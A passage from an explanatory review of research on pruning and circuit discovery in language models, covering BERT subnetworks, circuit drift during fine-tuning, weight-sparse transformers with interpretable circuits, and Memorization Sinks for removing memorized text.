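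With half the parts removed, subnetworks from 12 random seeds all came within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary test sentences. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran". On "if" sentences like this one, accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork that did best on them scored 19.5% on pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Another scored 41.4% on the swaps but 18.0% on the "if" sentences.

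Matching the full model's predictions made circuits more alike in the Edge Pruning experiment, but it did not determine what these subnetworks would do on unfamiliar sentences. Testing them on held-out examples like the training ones would not have revealed the problem. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed 70% of the parts, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on ordinary sentences but failed on almost all the misleading ones, because pruning to a high sparsity had kept the simpler part of what the model could do.

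All the subnetworks, at both sparsities, shared nine attention heads, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. Four of the nine attended mainly to words that occur in both sentences, a clue that is misleading in the test sentences. The nine heads also appeared in subnetworks from earlier in fine-tuning, before the model could handle such sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns a simple rule based on repeated words and later adds heads that build on it.

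Removing the nine shared heads from the full model greatly reduced its accuracy on the misleading sentences, because the later heads depend on their output. A developer who deleted the nine heads to stop the model from using the simple rule would therefore also impair its more careful judgement, which depends on both the shared heads and the later ones.

### Locations after further training

A location can also become outdated. Some methods for editing or fine-tuning a model first find the parts responsible for a skill and then train only those parts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026) tested whether the original location still applies as training continues. They fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on several tasks and extracted circuits at 20 points in each of ten passes through the data.

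They measured the change as

circuit distance = Σ |effect of connection now − effect of connection at the start|

where the effect is how much the output changes when the experimenter replaces what the connection carries. Circuits moved substantially during training. Connections to and from attention matrices changed more than those involving feed-forward matrices. Even for a task on which the model was over 85% accurate from the start, many of the important parts changed.

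The study also measured how consistent the circuits were at a single point in training. It compared how circuits found from two random samples, each a fifth of the data, ranked the connections. The rankings were more consistent for feed-forward connections than for attention connections. Less consistent estimates also produce larger distances between two points in training, so some of the apparent change in attention connections may come from the search. Comparing the distance during training with the distance between repeated searches on one unchanged model would separate the search's effect from real change.

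If the circuit does move during fine-tuning, training only the parts in the first circuit could freeze parts that the model would otherwise have come to use. Chen and colleagues argue that existing methods seem to succeed because researchers mostly apply them to factual knowledge, which depends more on the slower-changing feed-forward parts. Whether or not the circuit moves, a mask found before fine-tuning should be tested again afterwards, even if the model's accuracy has not changed.

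### What to report when masks disagree

Reporting masks from several runs instead of one at least shows how much the result depends on the search. The share of runs that select each part is more informative than the set of parts selected by every run, which tends to shrink as runs are added. But repeated runs of one method may all miss the same alternative, so a penalty on overlap between masks, like the one in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, is a better test of whether another circuit exists.

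*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This worked well for copying, where those connections recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance. It would have worked badly for the factual knowledge studied by Bayazit and colleagues, where removing the weights common to three masks barely affected the model's knowledge of those facts. The nine heads in BERT also appeared in every subnetwork but could not handle the harder sentences. Researchers who report the shared parts should therefore test how those parts perform alone and how the full model performs without them.

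Another option is to describe the function without claiming exactly where it is located. For example, the description "the model copies the word that followed this sequence earlier" can be true of many circuits at once. This avoids choosing between equivalent sets of connections, but Méloux and colleagues found that the description of the function may not be unique either. A description without a location is also of little use to a developer who wants to delete a memorized address.

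To check whether the first mask covers every place that could produce the address, the developer can remove the parts in that mask and run the search again on what remains. If a second subnetwork still produces the address, the first mask was incomplete. If the second search finds nothing, the result is more reassuring, though the circuits in GPT-2 show that the connections around a working alternative can hide it.

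## Training networks so that behaviours are easier to isolate

Pruning can isolate a behaviour in a small set of parts only if the network contains such a set. Many researchers suspect that when a network does not, the cause is superposition, in which the network learns more features (properties of the input that it detects) than it has neurons. Each feature is then spread across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. Some groups have therefore changed how they train networks, so that behaviours depend on smaller sets of parts that pruning could isolate.

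### Skills that share neurons

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, wanted to turn a general network into a smaller one that keeps a single skill. They began with an artificial task in which they knew every skill. The network receives six groups of three bits and six control bits that indicate which groups to use, and must decide whether the chosen groups contain an odd or even number of ones. They trained small networks on groups 0, 1 and 2, separately and combined, and did the same with groups 3, 4 and 5.

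The researchers then pruned the networks to keep the first combined skill, starting with the neurons whose removal least changed the loss on that skill. Accuracy fell quickly, but another 1,000 training steps often restored it. That is too few to learn the skill from scratch, so the pruned networks must have kept some of the mechanism. However, even networks pruned as far as possible without losing the first skill often kept some of the second combined skill. The overlap between the two skills varied greatly between random seeds.

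To separate them, Michaud and colleagues trained the intact networks for another 10,000 steps on the first skill with an added penalty, called a group lasso:

penalty = λ · Σ over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

This penalty favours putting the weights into fewer neurons. Four weights of 1, split equally between two neurons, give a penalty of √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83, but if one neuron holds the same total of squared weights, the penalty is √4 = 2. After this training, the researchers could remove more neurons and could no longer recover the second skill at any sparsity. But the extra training used only the first skill, so it may have erased the second instead of moving the two into separate neurons.

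Michaud and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, that are needed to predict Python code. They removed neurons and residual stream coordinates with low gradient-based scores, then trained the model further on Python. At first this worked better than removing parts at random, but the difference disappeared with training. In one comparison, the model pruned by score returned to the original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps, by which point the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301. The researchers conclude that the model does not seem to have separate "Python" neurons, or at least none that they could identify with their scores.

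This is weak evidence of where a behaviour is located, because further training lets the remaining weights learn to do what the removed ones did. The scores were also unreliable for residual stream coordinates. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the measured effect of removal was only 0.05 for these coordinates, compared with 0.80 for neurons. Pruning the coordinates by score was therefore not very different from pruning them at random.

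The group lasso made Llama's loss rise more slowly as neurons were removed, but it also made the unpruned model slightly worse. Pruning without the group lasso and then retraining was still more efficient.

Training a small network on only the desired skill would avoid the need to separate skills, but this does not always work. In a harder version of the bit task, 27 of 40 networks learned a combined skill when the training data included its component skills, but none of 40 learned it from the combined examples alone.

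### Holding nearly all the weights at zero

A group at OpenAI made the whole network sparse from the start. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, described transformers trained on Python code as follows:

1. Update all the weights with an ordinary training step.
2. In each matrix, keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero.
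3. Repeat, lowering the share of weights kept over the first half of training.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training applies magnitude pruning at every step, so the network learns to work within the limit on nonzero weights. A pruned weight still receives updates and can return if it becomes large enough. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates on the weights, which gave slightly worse models at every sparsity.

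Each neuron in such a network can use only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the network has less opportunity to spread a concept over many of them. To test whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task they froze the model and learned a mask over its nodes. A node is a neuron, a query, key or value coordinate inside an attention head, or a residual stream coordinate at a point where a block reads or writes it.

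The mask keeps a node if its learned score is above zero. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept, using a variant of the straight-through estimator based on the slope of a sigmoid. Each removed node takes its mean value over the training text. The researchers then choose the smallest number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

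A circuit that reaches this loss with everything else held at its mean is sufficient for the task. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit from the full model, and performance on the task collapsed. Performance can collapse even when the model contains another working circuit, as the alternative circuits in GPT-2 showed.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text. Size is measured as the number of connections, or nonzero weights between the nodes kept, so part of the difference follows directly from the sparse weights. Ten coordinates feeding ten neurons have 100 connections in an ordinary model, but ten if nine out of ten weights are zero. The smaller circuits are easier to trace, but they do not necessarily contain 16 times fewer neurons.

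Sparsity also makes the model less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but a higher loss on ordinary code. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable ordinary model, both to train and to run. This is an extreme case of the hardware problem with unstructured pruning. An H100 processor can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on full blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion outside the hardware units built for such blocks.

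Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list this limit and the cost of training as unsolved problems.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

One of the tasks is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

| Place in the model | Nodes | What they do |
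|---|---:|---|
| Input to the first feed-forward block | 2 | One coordinate represents an opening single quote, the other an opening double quote |
| Neurons in that block | 2 | Combine the two inputs |
| Output of that block | 2 | One coordinate is positive for either quote; the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
| Input to a later attention head | 2 | The head reads the same two coordinates |
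| Inside the head | 3 | The query is constant, the key comes from the first coordinate and the value from the second |
| Output of the head | 1 | Positive inside a double-quoted string, negative inside a single-quoted one |

The key makes the head attend to the opening quote, and the value copies that quote's type to the end of the string. Suppose the value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, and the head places 90% of its attention on the opening quote. If the other positions contribute nothing, the head's output is +0.9 or −0.9, which determines the closing quote.

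Gao and colleagues checked that the query acts as a constant. Fixing it at one value raised the model's loss over all its training text by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. Like the neurons in Yavuz's experiment with capital-city questions, the query mainly supplies a constant level.

The two neurons and the head's query–key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. With so few connections, a researcher might be able to trace the circuit without first choosing a task. The other circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand were harder to separate from the rest of the model.

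One of these subnetworks determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to mistakenly close only one. We would also expect an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment to make the model close a short, flat list with two brackets instead of one.

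Gao and colleagues used the mechanism to predict two errors on inputs unlike those in the task, and the full model made both. Because these predictions went beyond the task, their success is better evidence than the circuit's low loss. But the researchers had to simplify this circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They also chose the three tasks they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day to interpret.

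### Whether the small circuits belong to the model

The main criticism is that the mask might create these circuits, as masks can in untrained networks. A February 2026 post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeats the method on new tasks and reports evidence supporting this concern. According to the post, looking only for smaller circuits with lower task loss can produce misleading explanations of the model.

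Several choices in the original method add to the risk. The loss rewards right answers instead of agreement with the full model, and each task has only two possible answers. The researchers also ran up to 256 searches per combination of model and task to find good settings, then rescaled and shifted the circuit's output scores. They acknowledge that rescaling and shifting the scores may not be justified in general. The control on a network with random weights would be useful here too.

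Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. One such test replaces the values of removed nodes with resampled ones, and in early experiments it was much harder to pass than a test that replaces them with means. They argue that using means seldom makes a circuit look better than it is, since unusual values should harm the model more often than they help.

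*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids the problem of task masks by examining what single weights do over the whole range of training text. Among the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, its automated method found interpretable descriptions for up to 20–30% in sparse models and 0–3% in ordinary ones, when tested on new text. Weight sparsity therefore seems to make a model easier to understand even without a search for circuits, though most of the important weights remained unexplained.

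### Reserving neurons for memorized text

Sparse weights are a resource-intensive solution if a developer only wants to remove memorized text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, began by testing how well existing localization methods work after ordinary training. They trained a 344-million-weight model on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used Chang and colleagues' code to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated text.

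Both Hard Concrete and integrated gradients erased some of the memorized text, but integrated gradients generally did less damage to the model's predictions on new stories. Integrated gradients removed the random tokens very well but the natural stories poorly. Hard Concrete removed neither kind of text well, and removing natural stories did more damage. Tests with artificial text may therefore make localization look easier than it is for the poems and addresses that a model learns in ordinary training.

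Ghosal and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the difference. In a simplified two-layer linear network, gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the network must raise an output by 1 to memorize an example. A single new weight of 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares. If four existing features are also active on the example, four new weights of 0.25 produce the same increase but add only 0.25 to the sum. At least under the assumptions of the proof, training therefore favours spreading the memory over features that serve other text.

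Ghosal and colleagues tried to isolate memorization by letting repeated text change only one set of neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other text change only the rest. The model learned less about language because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons then harmed the model further because the other neurons had adapted to them during training.

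The Memorization Sinks method trains a shared set of neurons on every text, plus some additional neurons selected for each text. In the small model, each feed-forward block has 4,096 neurons, of which 70%, or about 2,870, are always active. The remaining 1,230 or so are the sinks. During training, each text's identification number switches on about 370 sinks, the same ones every time that text appears, and the other sinks stay off.

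Other texts each activate a given sink only about 30% of the time, so they have fewer chances to overwrite what the sink has learned. The shared neurons accumulate knowledge useful for many stories, but updates from other texts keep interfering with their memory of any particular story. Because each sink is often off, the shared neurons also learn to work without it. After training, the developer removes all the sinks.

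On the children's stories, the resulting model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. The ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was almost zero. With the sinks removed, the new model's loss on them was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so the shared neurons still held some of the memory. The method balanced forgetting and general performance better than either localization method.

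Ghosal and colleagues also trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens, mostly of web text. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still benefited from seeing the stories repeatedly, and deleting the duplicates would have removed that benefit.

The method depends on recognizing repeated text during training. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had the wrong identification number, but isolated much less of the memory when 50% did. In the larger experiments, the number was computed from a document's exact tokens, so two copies that differ by one word would usually activate different sinks. The researchers have not tested whether an attacker could recover the removed text. They also removed all the sinks at once, so the results do not show that a developer could delete one story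 and keep the others.

### From specially trained models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained a four-layer sparse model with "bridges" that translate between its residual stream and that of an existing four-layer ordinary model. During training they ran the early layers of one model followed by the later layers of the other, and penalized any difference from the ordinary model's output.

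They then found a coordinate for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Like the interventions of De Cao and colleagues, this is evidence that the change can control the model's choice, but it doesn't show how the model normally makes that choice. The change can also involve many of the ordinary model's neurons at once, so it doesn't identify a few neurons to remove.

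Gao and colleagues also found that the two kinds of model have high losses on the same tokens, which is further evidence that they are alike. The correlation between their per-token losses was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two ordinary models trained from different random seeds. However, models with quite different circuits could also perform this similarly.

The specially trained models are more informative about the search methods than about the original network. Michaud and colleagues used the same measure of neuron importance before and after training with a group lasso penalty, and pruning worked better afterwards. A poor mask in an ordinary network can therefore result from skills sharing neurons rather than from a faulty search. But the extra training changed the weights, so the neurons found afterwards may not be the ones the original network used for the skill.

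The methods also differ in when a developer must decide what to isolate. Memorization Sinks cannot help with an address that leaks from a model already in use, because the model would have had to store the address in the sinks during training. A bridged sparse model can be trained later, but training one to match everything a leading model does would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on examples of an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, though it would then be a guide to the larger model only on similar inputs.
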